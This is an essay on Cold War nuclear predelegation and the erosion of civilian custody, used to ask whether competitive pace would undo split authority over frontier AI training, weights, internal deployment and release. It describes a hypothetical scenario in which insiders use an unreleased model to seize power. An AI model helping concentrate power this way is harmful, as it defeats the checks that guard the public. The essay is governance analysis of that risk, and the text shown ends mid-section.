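# Nuclear predelegation and whether speed would undo divided control of frontier AI

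## What do split authority and predelegation mean?

Nuclear predelegation is a political leader's advance permission for military commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a further order. American presidents gave such permission during the Cold War because they feared that a Soviet attack would leave commanders with no time to ask for orders, or nobody to ask. The practice conflicts with an older precaution, dividing control of a dangerous thing so that nobody can take a grave step with it alone. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises the same conflict. A few companies train systems whose misuse could do great harm, which is a reason to divide control of them, but these companies also work fast and compete with rivals, so there is a reason to let one person decide.

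### Three powers over a dangerous technology

Split authority means that no single person or body can take a consequential step alone. The simplest case is a vault that opens only with two keys, held by two people. Whoever wants to open it needs a second approver, the other person or body whose consent the rule requires.

The rule can divide different powers over a dangerous technology: custody, which is physical possession and control of it; supply, which is the power to make it, or the parts it needs to work, and hand them over; and the right to order its use. In the late 1940s a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, made and kept the American bombs, while the air force had the aircraft and the president decided on use. A general who wanted to start a nuclear war on his own would have lacked the bombs. The military gradually took over custody in the following years, partly through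 a 1956 agreement on emergency transfers.

American practice never required a second person's consent to the president's order. Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* that only the president can order nuclear use, a rule that rests largely on policy tradition and that the National Security Council first codified in 1948. A country can therefore divide custody of its weapons carefully and still let one person order their use. For the same reason, describing control of a technology as divided tells the reader little unless the description specifies which power is divided.

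### Orders, successors and advance permission

Suppose an American air-defence commander in 1960 has nuclear-tipped missiles and sees Soviet bombers approaching. If he reaches the president, who tells him to fire, he is acting on an ordinary order. If the president is dead and the vice president has taken office and tells him to fire, the order comes by succession, in which an office's full authority passes to a named replacement when its holder is dead or disabled. If he can't reach anyone and fires because a written instruction from the president already allows it in this situation, he is using predelegated authority. The president has still made the decision, but without seeing the attack. President Eisenhower's instructions covered emergencies so urgent that neither he nor anyone entitled to act for him could decide the particular case in time.

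Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has studied these arrangements for more than thirty years. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare the alternatives for a war that begins with a strike on Washington. Succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. The attack could kill many of them or cut them off, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Under what Feaver and Geers call devolution, military command drops automatically from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the next-ranking officer. They doubt that this would survive a legal challenge and see a risk of several "presidents" at once if communications failed, recovered and failed again. Predelegation looks better on both counts. The president can make the permission as narrow as he likes and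 can take command back when communications are restored.

In their account, the commander gets conditional authority in practice, while legal authority stays with the elected leader. They also point out that a permission meant for when all communication has failed is useless unless the commander already has everything he needs to launch. He can then launch whether or not the conditions hold, and make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him, so the conditions bind him only as far as he chooses to honour them.

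A standing delegation is a transfer of decision rights that stays in force until someone withdraws it. Predelegation usually takes this form, because the permission has to be in place before the emergency comes. Subdelegation means passing delegated authority on to a lower level, for instance when a commander lets his deputy decide in his absence.

### The always/never dilemma

Feaver (2017) describes what he calls the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to the United States Senate. He begins with this dilemma to explain why a president who alone may order nuclear use would give any of that power away. Nuclear weapons must always be available when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who believed that a clever first strike could make them unusable would have a strong reason to strike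 first. Yet the weapons must never go off by accident or without authorisation, because a single detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop.

The "never" side covers two kinds of failure. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, separates accidental use, which comes from sloppy handling or faulty design, from unauthorised use, in which military personnel decide to fire without permission. They might do so for their own ends, or because a field commander sees no other way to avoid defeat. Engineering deals fairly well with accidents. American warheads, for example, contain sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has undergone the spin and altitude changes of a real delivery. Preventing unauthorised use requires other measures, such as a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon inert until someone enters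 the right code.

The lock also shows why the two demands conflict, since it stops both a thief and a loyal commander whose superiors died before they could send him the code. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones, and call the problem a trilemma. A country could in principle satisfy "always" and "never" with utterly reliable officers who needed no approval from politicians, but few democracies would accept that.

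Feaver describes the possible answers as a range between two kinds of control. Assertive control keeps decisions, and the means of carrying them out, at the top, while delegative control gives both to lower commanders. Real systems fall somewhere in between. The terms describe the level at which people decide, not who those people are. Arceneaux notes that Pakistan spent most of its nuclear history under military dictatorship, so a highly assertive system there could still have had a general at its head.

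Fear of an attack on the leadership, which strategists call decapitation, favours delegation. Under purely assertive control, an enemy can make hundreds of missiles and bombers useless without finding and destroying them, by killing the few people who may give the order or cutting the lines that would carry it. Under predelegation, the enemy can still kill the president, but the retaliation will come anyway, so the attack gains much less. Predelegation is also cheap. Feaver and Geers call it "essentially free" compared with the cost of communications built to survive every conceivable attack.

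This argument depends on two conditions. The enemy must be able to act faster than leaders can decide or be replaced, and failing to respond must be disastrous. If either condition is missing, the case for delegating authority in advance is much weaker.

The threat a state faces also doesn't settle how much authority it will delegate. When Arceneaux tested Feaver's ideas on India and Pakistan, differences in threat and vulnerability explained little of the difference between the two command systems. The military's role in politics explained more. Where officers intervened more in government, they secured procedures that let them respond faster. This is a working paper on only two countries, so it is limited evidence. But it suggests asking whether people who claim urgency would gain authority if others believed them.

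Feaver told the Senate about a "paradox of control", in which superiors impose restrictions so cumbersome that subordinates work around them to get their jobs done. The superiors may not know about these workarounds or understand them. A rule that requires approval for everything can therefore leave the approver with less control than a narrower rule would.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. A training run is a long computation on many specialised chips that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in response to data. A model update is any change to a model already in use. It may be further training, which alters the weights, or a change to the tools, instructions and safeguards around them. Release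 means making the model available to customers or the public, through the company's servers or by publishing the weights.

Custody of a model's weights differs from custody of a bomb because weights are a computer file, which can be copied. When a civilian agency held the bombs, the air force did not have them. But someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place and, with enough chips, can run the model elsewhere, however custody of the original is divided.

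Internal deployment comes between training and release, and its definition is in dispute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, once the system is doing useful work there. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the word "only". They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it.

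The choice of definition determines what a rule about internal deployment would cover. Under the narrower definition, the rule would not apply if a company released a model and then used it to develop its successor. The definition of Charnock and colleagues would cover that case, but not an executive who uses an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, because that is not AI research. A scheme meant to guard against insiders would have to cover both cases.

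It would also have to apply well before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it. The internal version can be more dangerous than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request and often use in research. An internal system may also be able to run code on the company's servers, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do.

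A split-authority scheme for AI would require two parties to approve some of these acts. The acts it might cover differ in the power they involve.

| Act | Power at stake | What a second approver might have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Supply of chips; the order to begin | The start of a run above a certain size |
| Copying or moving weights | Custody | Each new place where a full copy will exist |
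| Model update | The order to change a system in use | Changes that add capabilities or remove safeguards |
| Internal deployment | The order to use the model; access to it | Which staff may use it, for which tasks and with which safeguards |
| Release | Supply to outsiders | The first release and any later widening of access |

All the entries in the last column are start decisions, which begin or widen something. A stop decision halts or restricts something already under way, and a scheme may require two approvals for one kind of decision but not the other. It may also contain exceptions. An emergency clause shortens or suspends the normal approval process when an emergency is declared. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to what rivals have done, and some companies' own rules already include one.

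### Why anyone would want a second approver

The main reason is fear of what one insider, or a handful, could do with sole control of a decisive system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their firm's next model and, with nobody overseeing them, begin using it to gather power. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of their work, which would remove that check. Charnock and colleagues also list concentration of power within AI companies and misuse by insiders among the concerns that internal deployment raises.

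The scenario is hypothetical, and how seriously to take it depends on how much advantage an unreleased model gives the people who have it. Some evidence suggests that the advantage is already considerable for ordinary technical work. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model. But Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and being more productive at work is very different from being able to seize a state. Still, the case for a second approver does not depend on anyone planning a coup today, because such a rule is far easier to put in place before one person has sole control of a decisive system than afterwards.

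The nuclear precedent makes it doubtful that such a rule would last. Presidents who alone could order nuclear use still gave permission in advance, because they believed commanders might have no time to ask. Frontier developers start training runs often, update their models constantly, and can nearly always point to a competitor close behind. Would that pace turn divided control of frontier AI into standing permission for one actor to proceed alone, and which designs, if any, could prevent that?

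## How did civilian custody of American nuclear weapons give way to readiness?

Civilians had custody of every American nuclear weapon at the start of 1950 and of no finished weapon by the end of 1967. Presidents made the change in steps, nearly always because the armed forces told them that divided custody would slow the response to an attack. The fullest record is the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an official account by one party to the dispute that also sets out the other side's arguments. Censors removed many of its figures (Wellerstein and Kelly 2018), so it is often easier to say what share of the stockpile had moved than how many weapons.

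### The 1946 rule and Truman's refusal

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five full-time civilians, responsible for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. Supporters of the Act expected scientists to cooperate more readily with a civilian agency. They also thought such a destructive force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president.

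However, Congress made an exception that let the president order the AEC to hand weapons over to the military for any use he thought national defence required. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this power almost unchanged. AEC custody therefore checked the generals but not the president, and the military could obtain weapons by persuading him to use the exception, without having to persuade Congress to repeal the rule.

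The armed services began asking for custody of the weapons in December 1946. Their main argument, which General Kenneth Nichols drafted in 1948, was unity of command. He wanted a single chain of authority from the president down to the units that would fight, because a function "controlled by two masters" might fail through confusion about who had to do what. He also argued that crews would trust a weapon in battle only if they had handled, assembled and repaired it themselves.

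David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, objected to military custody on broader grounds. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), he argued that the bomb was a unique instrument with the widest political implications, and that the law creating the AEC touched on the president's constitutional powers. He suspected the military was using a technical question about storage to get answers about when and against whom the country would use the bomb. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made a practical objection. The weapons needed constant inspection and testing, and he doubted that soldiers could learn to do this well or to spot possible improvements.

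In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, asked President Truman to give the military custody of the weapons. Truman refused. Wainstein and colleagues report him saying that he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to use the bomb. Burr (2025), an analyst at the National Security Archive, quotes him as saying that these were not military weapons because they were "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". His formal reply instead cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation.

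After the refusal, the AEC still had custody but lacked the staff to exercise it alone. The military trained its own technicians, and by 1950 they were doing most of the inspection and maintenance under AEC supervision. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, eleven AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel. These changes greatly weakened Bradbury's objection but not Lilienthal's, which had never depended on who was better at looking after the weapons.

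### The transfers of 1950 to 1955

Bombs of this period had two parts, a non-nuclear assembly and a capsule of nuclear material, and could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule. In the summer of 1950, with war under way in Korea, Truman let the military store assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. This was meant to speed up the first strikes and save scarce transport aircraft. The capsules stayed with the AEC in the United States, ready to follow by air.

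In the spring of 1951 Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had also asked the president for a small number of capsules. Truman had already decided to agree by the time he saw Dean on 6 April. The weapons went to an air force unit on Guam in June, and the official reason was national defence. In the AEC's own account of these years, Dean called the transfer the end of the AEC's "civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve". *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* forwarded that account to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961.

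A year later, Dean had adopted the military's measure of success. In a memorandum to the National Security Council's executive secretary, Dean (1952) wrote that the country's best interests regarding atomic weapons lay in "readiness to deliver effectively atomic attack when ordered". He offered to work with the Joint Chiefs on a plan, subject to the president's approval, to put more weapons in military hands. Adopting the military's measure was a larger concession than any single transfer, because if readiness is the only measure, a civilian custodian can only count as a delay.

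Truman approved the *NSC agreed concepts regarding atomic weapons* on 10 September 1952. The Defense Department would have custody of all weapons abroad, and of as many at home "as may be needed to assure operational flexibility and military readiness", while the AEC would keep the rest. Because the Joint Chiefs said how many weapons readiness required, the size of the AEC's share now depended largely on the military's estimate of its own needs.

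The Department of Defense also wanted the remaining weapons. In an undated statement, *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting secretary gave six reasons for transferring every completed weapon. He argued that atomic weapons did not differ basically from others, that emergency war plans depended on having the right types in the right places, and that two parallel lines of authority duplicated work. He expected coordination to become much harder as the stockpile grew and came to include missiles, rockets and shells. He also argued that divided custody let too many people see the war plans and interfered with budgeting and training. None of the six reasons concerned how quickly an attack might come, so the case for readiness was as much about the volume of work as about speed.

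A memorandum from the National Security Council (1953) records that the acting secretaries of state and defence agreed to recommend this full transfer. On 20 June 1953 President Eisenhower approved a narrower one, of enough capsules to match the assemblies already aboard ships and at bases under sole American control. The AEC account that Belk forwarded gives as the reason that the assemblies were useless without capsules close at hand. The compromise of 1950 had thus become an argument for going further. The pressure had not been constant, though, since in 1951 the Joint Chiefs themselves had rejected a proposal to match capsules to assemblies as "untimely".

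By October 1954 the Defense Department's requests covered about 45 per cent of the stockpile. It now also wanted weapons on bomber bases inside the United States, because its commanders planned to use most of their allotment in the first few days of a war. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, recommended that the AEC keep custody of weapons even after they moved to military bases. The Commission sided with the secretary of defence, and Eisenhower approved the transfers that December.

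The AEC did resist over thermonuclear weapons, the far more powerful hydrogen bombs. On 29 August 1955 Eisenhower ruled that any weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, equivalent to 600,000 tons of TNT, would stay in AEC custody wherever it was stored. (The AEC account dates the ruling to 20 August, but the Defense Department's history gives the 29th repeatedly.)

### Military officers as the AEC's custodians

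To carry out the 1955 ruling, the AEC had to post civilians to military bases and ships. Under interim procedures of September 1955, nobody could insert a capsule into a high-yield weapon without the AEC custodian's approval and presence. This split authority had a weakness from the start because the AEC relied largely on the military's communications networks to reach its own custodians.

The Joint Chiefs complained in February 1956 that civilian custody seriously limited readiness. Civilians had to accompany capsules on flights and supply ships, and crews could not load a complete weapon before the president had authorised its transfer. A bomber that evacuated its base with an incomplete weapon would have to land again before it could attack. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, told Strauss that April that the dual system served no real purpose. Wilson also thought that a civilian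 aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

His remedy was to let military commanders act as agents of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), since they would obey its rules as faithfully as civilians would. An AEC list of business shows that the commissioners approved a paper on responsibilities for these weapons on 2 May, subject to changes. The final agreement of 4 June 1956 replaced civilian custodians on ships, aircraft and vehicles with designated officers, and allowed crews to load complete weapons in aircraft. In February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, the use of military custodians spread to every location where the services held high-yield weapons.

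These officers were often the commanders of the bases and ships. The Defense Department's history describes them as directly responsible to the AEC, and the AEC formally kept custody. But a ship's captain now guarded, on the AEC's behalf, weapons that his own ship carried for use in war. Wilson may have been right that officers would follow the rules, but the new procedure removed the only approver who didn't answer to the commander who wanted the weapon.

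### The memorandum of 4 May 1956

The AEC also still held a large reserve of weapons, which the military would need quickly in a war. A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed delays in authorising transfers and notifying the custodians. On 23 March 1956 the Department of Defense (1956) and the AEC told Eisenhower in a joint letter that such delays could occur even without the disruption of an attack. The letter does not give the length of the delays. The two agencies proposed handling urgent peacetime transfers by telephone, with the president still approving each one, and making transfer automatic in a "Defense Emergency". They assured him that a transfer was only preparatory and did not "imply authority to use the weapons".

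Eisenhower agreed on 4 April, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Department of Defense then signed the *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956). Accounts differ on when it took effect. The AEC's 1961 paper gives 1 June, while the Defense Department's history puts it a month after Eisenhower's directive. A published transcription of the memorandum, if accurate, shows that it took effect on 4 May, the day both parties signed, and that clause 9 set 1 July as the date for implementing the procedure.

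Clause 1 defines three forms of Defense Emergency. The first was a major attack by a member of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" on American forces overseas or on allied forces anywhere. The second was an overt attack of any type on the United States. The head of a command under the Joint Chiefs, or someone higher, had to confirm either kind of attack. The third form required no attack. The head of Continental Air Defense Command only had to declare "Air Defense Readiness" or "Air Defense Emergency", or issue or confirm a yellow or red warning.

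Any of these conditions released every finished weapon in the AEC's custody except those red-tagged as temporarily unavailable (clause 2). Clause 6 lists seven other commanders who could declare an emergency: those for Alaska, the Atlantic, Europe, the Far East and the Pacific, the naval commander for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, and the head of Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear bomber force. If more commanders received this power, the Defense Department only had to notify the AEC.

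To obtain release under clause 3, the military commander at the storage site, or his representative, signed a certificate stating that one of the authorised commanders or a higher authority had declared an emergency, and wrote a secret code word on it. The AEC custodian then had to hand over everything "immediately" to that commander. The AEC and the Defense Department chose the code word together. The AEC gave it to its custodians, and the department gave it to the authorised commanders, a few of their deputies and staff, and higher authorities (clause 5).

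Air-defence alerts needed the certificate but no code word. According to clause 4, the Defense Department thought code words would interfere with established air-defence warning procedures. Under the same clause, an alert counted as authentic notification in itself, because the president had already approved the air-defence commander's power to declare one. The lightest check therefore applied to the only kind of emergency that could begin with a warning alone.

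Under clause 7, the president and the AEC's chairman would immediately receive a report that transfer "has been initiated", but nobody had to ask them first. The weapons were to go back to the AEC when the emergency ended, and under clause 8 the same commanders or higher authority would decide when it had ended.

If the head of Strategic Air Command confirmed an attack and declared an emergency, an officer at a storage site would certify the declaration and receive the weapons, and custody would pass immediately to the Defense Department. The AEC custodian could check the code word as evidence that the declaration was genuine, but he had no means of judging whether it was justified and no right to wait until he knew. Under this emergency clause, the military would receive the weapons and also declare the emergency, certify it and decide when it was over.

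The risk was easier to accept because Eisenhower had approved the conditions in advance, a commander who declared a false emergency would have had to explain himself within hours, and having a weapon did not give him the right to use it. That last safeguard was weakest in air defence, where Eisenhower gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons during the same period.

The AEC account that Belk forwarded says the spring of 1956 ended "any concerted effort" by the Commission to invoke the principle of civilian control. The Commission's later objections were narrower. For example, it worried that exercises with live weapons might cause an accidental nuclear explosion, and it wanted the services to train with dummies. The Joint Chiefs replied that real weapons were essential to readiness, and Eisenhower sided with the Defense Department in November 1960.

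### The end of AEC custody

The stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in early 1947 to more than 12,000 by mid-1959. In February 1959, with the AEC's agreement, Eisenhower ordered the transfer to the military of all weapons at military locations, including those above 600 kilotons. About 82 per cent of the stockpile was then in military custody. The AEC kept only a reserve at storage sites in the United States.

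A revised memorandum, effective 4 March 1960, ended automatic transfer. After a declaration of emergency, the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority now had to order the release of the AEC's weapons, and the code word had to accompany the order. This moved the decision up from individual commanders, but the military could still make it alone. The revision applied only to weapons the AEC still held, and presidential directives for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left it with less than 10 per cent of the stockpile.

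Readiness was compatible with some forms of divided custody. The United States had found AEC custodians too slow for its own forces, but it insisted on a second custodian for the nuclear weapons it supplied to its allies. Some Nike Hercules air-defence missiles in the hands of NATO allies had to stand on their launchers with American nuclear warheads attached. American custodians kept the arming plugs, without which the warheads could not detonate, along with the motor igniters and control of the firing console. For some faster systems, such as the Thor ballistic missile, the Defense Department said that removing a vital part would take too long, so it relied on an American custodian's control of the launch.

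By 1966 the AEC's share of the weapons had fallen to about 6 per cent, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving it up, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. In February 1967 President Johnson directed the AEC to deliver the weapons to the Defense Department, and the two agencies signed an agreement to do so in March. According to the Defense Department's history, officials had come to accept that AEC custody of warheads on missiles in silos and submarines would seriously weaken deterrence, because the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes.

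## What could commanders do without asking the president?

Between 1956 and 1959, President Eisenhower gave commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. He granted this authority in steps, and separately from custody of the weapons. The first step covered only air defence over the United States and its coastal waters. By the last step, a few senior commanders could answer a nuclear attack with a strike on the Soviet Union if they could not reach the president or anyone entitled to act for him.

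### Air defence, 1955 and 1956

In August 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how technology could improve the country's defences. Killian's panel told the National Security Council in March 1955 that nuclear warheads should become the main weapon in American air defence, because a large blast would make up for poor aim against fast, high-flying bombers. It also said the military should have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reproduces parts of the study.

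The panel wanted to engage bombers as soon as the warning system identified them, while they were still far from their targets. Officers might not be able to get the president's permission in time during the short, confused period after detection. The panel saw little danger in letting them fire without it, because the warheads were small and would explode too high to do much harm on the ground. Firing all of them would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb. This reasoning applied only to weapons fired at aircraft in flight and did not support advance permission for bombing cities.

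The government's basic security policy of March 1956 left the president to decide what use to authorise in advance (The President and the Bomb reproduces part of it in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*). On 18 April Eisenhower signed the Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense, in which "expenditure" meant use. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarised its terms two years later in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. He wrote that it covered defence against air attack in the United States and its possessions, and in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. Censors have removed a third item from his list. Revised rules for intercepting aircraft, dated 7 December 1956, put the authority into effect. A few weeks later the air force declared its first nuclear air-defence rocket, the Genie, ready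 for use.

In September 1957, General Earle Partridge, the head of Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News & World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He expected his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". The authorisation was supposed to be secret, but the Pentagon had cleared the interview. Few people noticed the interview until the *New York Times* cited it in October 1958, after which the Defense Department issued clearer rules against discussing the subject.

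### The authorisation of May 1957

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader document. According to Lay's summary, commanders could now use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States by sea as well as by air, and to defend American forces on foreign territory or in international waters against forces of the Sino-Soviet Bloc. The document also provided for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States, subject to agreements with any friendly country used to launch the strike.

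A draft from that February shows the safeguards officials had in mind. According to Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a commander could act only if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. He could not use nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to protect minor forces. He had to limit the number and size of weapons to what the military targets required, and report to the president at once.

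The State Department had reason to resist, since it would have to deal with the allies on whose soil much of this might happen. But a week before Eisenhower signed, two senior diplomats, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to accept the most destructive of the new permissions. It would give the head of Strategic Air Command advance authority in case a nuclear attack cut him off from the president.

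The rule Lay quotes allowed the authority to extend down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces where this was "necessary and appropriate", but no lower. The new authorisation had not yet taken effect, because Eisenhower had made it conditional on detailed instructions that the Defense Department had to write, the State Department had to accept and he had to approve. That work took until 1959, and the air-defence authorisation of 1956 stayed in force in the meantime.

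Eisenhower described the authority he had delegated more narrowly than the document he had signed did. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for 19 August 1958 records a talk with John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about who should keep the largest weapons. Eisenhower told him that officers had authority to act if an enemy attacked the United States or its forces, but only for "tactical response". Great retaliatory action was "not for military officers to authorize". Yet the authorisation he had signed fifteen months earlier allowed officers to authorise such action in one case. He may have been thinking of a war in which he could still give orders.

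### How Eisenhower narrowed the drafts

State and Defense brought a draft of the instructions to the White House on 27 June 1958. According to Burr's (2001) introduction to the declassified record of the meeting, Eisenhower objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He also conceded that the need for a fast response might require more delegation. Dulles expected the instructions to leak, and feared that allied governments would then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the readers to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown the text to nobody else.

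The meeting also settled a dispute over defending American forces abroad. The Defense Department had to amend the draft so that no commander could use nuclear weapons for that purpose in breach of an agreement with the host country. Each commander would receive one sealed copy, with guidance on the agreements that affected him. Eisenhower asked the State Department to try to revise any agreements that stopped American forces from defending themselves, so the concession to allies was less firm than it looked.

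Lay reviewed the next version in early September for Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, and found several passages that a commander could interpret more broadly than the president intended. The draft defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces, but its examples included a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. The draft also allowed a commander to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet Bloc. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might belong to a country in the region instead.

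Lay's most important point was that, with long-range weapons, defence under the draft's terms might amount to retaliation. The draft let a commander strike all elements of the attacking forces, including those inside Bloc territory. A commander in Europe who was allowed to hit any base supporting an attack would in practice have permission to bomb the Soviet Union, although the draft described this as protecting his own troops.

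*Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* records that Gray discussed this draft with the president on 10 September. When officials returned with a revision in December, Gray acknowledged that the earlier wording had been too broad. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for 19 December, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, explains the new limit. American forces could pursue an attacker into any territory they needed to except the Soviet Union, which they could enter only if the United States had been attacked. This restriction did not cover China. Eisenhower thought that American forces might hit Chinese bases that threatened them but would not go so far as to hit Chungking, a large inland city, "with big weapons".

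Eisenhower was still uneasy. He asked whether a commander would suddenly decide, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to keep the rest of his force safe. He also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Quarles replied that the paper contained only principles and that separate instructions to each commander, which the president would approve, would deal with such cases. Eisenhower did not press the point but kept the paper for further study.

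At the same meeting, Eisenhower restricted subdelegation. According to the National Security Archive, which obtained a fuller text of the record, he did not want the authority to pass to a lower commander, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. The Seventh Army was a numbered field army, so its commander was just senior enough to qualify under the 1957 rule. That rule had given general permission to delegate down to his level, but Eisenhower would now, in effect, decide each case himself.

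Eisenhower kept intervening through 1959. On 2 November he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, seeking wording that would not risk "giving license" to commanders and asking to approve any supplementary guidance himself. He also told Gates to meet the authorised commanders so that they would all understand the instructions the same way. Burr reads the letter as evidence that Eisenhower had real personal control over the text. The letter also shows the limit of that control, because once the sealed copies went out, he had to rely on the commanders to interpret cases nobody had foreseen.

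### The instructions of 1959

Accounts date the approval of the "instructions" differently because two sets of papers share that name. Eisenhower approved a general version in January 1959 and revised it until May 1960. Late in 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared separate instructions for individual commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command.

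The general version ruled out a nuclear response to minor incidents. According to the National Security Archive (2001), an attack on American forces abroad qualified for one only if it struck "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". Two torpedo hits on the carrier would probably not have met this test, though a commander who expected more might have disagreed.

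| | April 1956 | May 1957 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Air-defence commanders | Designated commanders, none below the head of a numbered field army, fleet or air force | The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command, Atlantic Command and some others; for retaliation, also the secretary of defence |
| Trigger | Air attack on the United States | Air or sea attack on the United States; Bloc attack on American forces abroad; nuclear attack on the continental United States | Much the same, but an attack on forces abroad had to be a major one |
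| Permitted targets | The attacking aircraft | The attacking forces; in retaliation, the enemy | The attacking forces, but not inside the Soviet Union unless the United States was under attack; in retaliation, the enemy identified as responsible |
| Effort to reach the president | None, by Partridge's account | In the February draft, a commander could act if he was unable to get a decision or had no time to | For defence, the same test of urgency; for retaliation, communication had to be impossible |
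| When the authority lapsed | No time limit in Lay's summary; the 1959 instructions left it unchanged | Never took effect without further instructions | As soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a stand-in |

In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs explained that they were stricter about retaliation because they assumed that after a nuclear attack the president would know roughly as much as the Defense Department about its strength and source. Commanders would have no better information than he did, so he should give the order. They could retaliate without his order only if immediate communication between the president and responsible defence officials had broken down, and only if the attack was real and had been confirmed through procedures he had approved.

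The Atlantic commander's instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, contain a more troubling passage. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all before acting. Only if none worked could he assume that the United States had been attacked. Loss of contact would then be both the reason he could not ask the president and evidence of an attack, even though a technical fault could also cut contact. Eisenhower had wanted it to be "very clear" that a commander knew an attack had in fact occurred, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Censors have removed most of the text around the passage, so the Atlantic commander may have needed other evidence as well.

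The lapse clause could stop a strike already under way only if the weapon could be recalled. Under the Atlantic instructions, the commander was to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. If the president regained contact, he could cancel a strike by bombers still in the air, but not one by ballistic missiles already launched.

### Why bombers and cities had different rules

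The fullest short statement of the rules is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a memorandum that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Johnson on 23 September 1964. Johnson had approved updated instructions that March, which officials regarded as basically the same as Eisenhower's. Bundy sorted the emergencies into four cases.

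Two of the situations were defensive: a nuclear attack on the United States through the air or space, and an imminent missile attack from the sea. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea without contacting the president if the delay in contacting him would make it impossible to prevent the attack. They did not have to wait for a submarine to fire.

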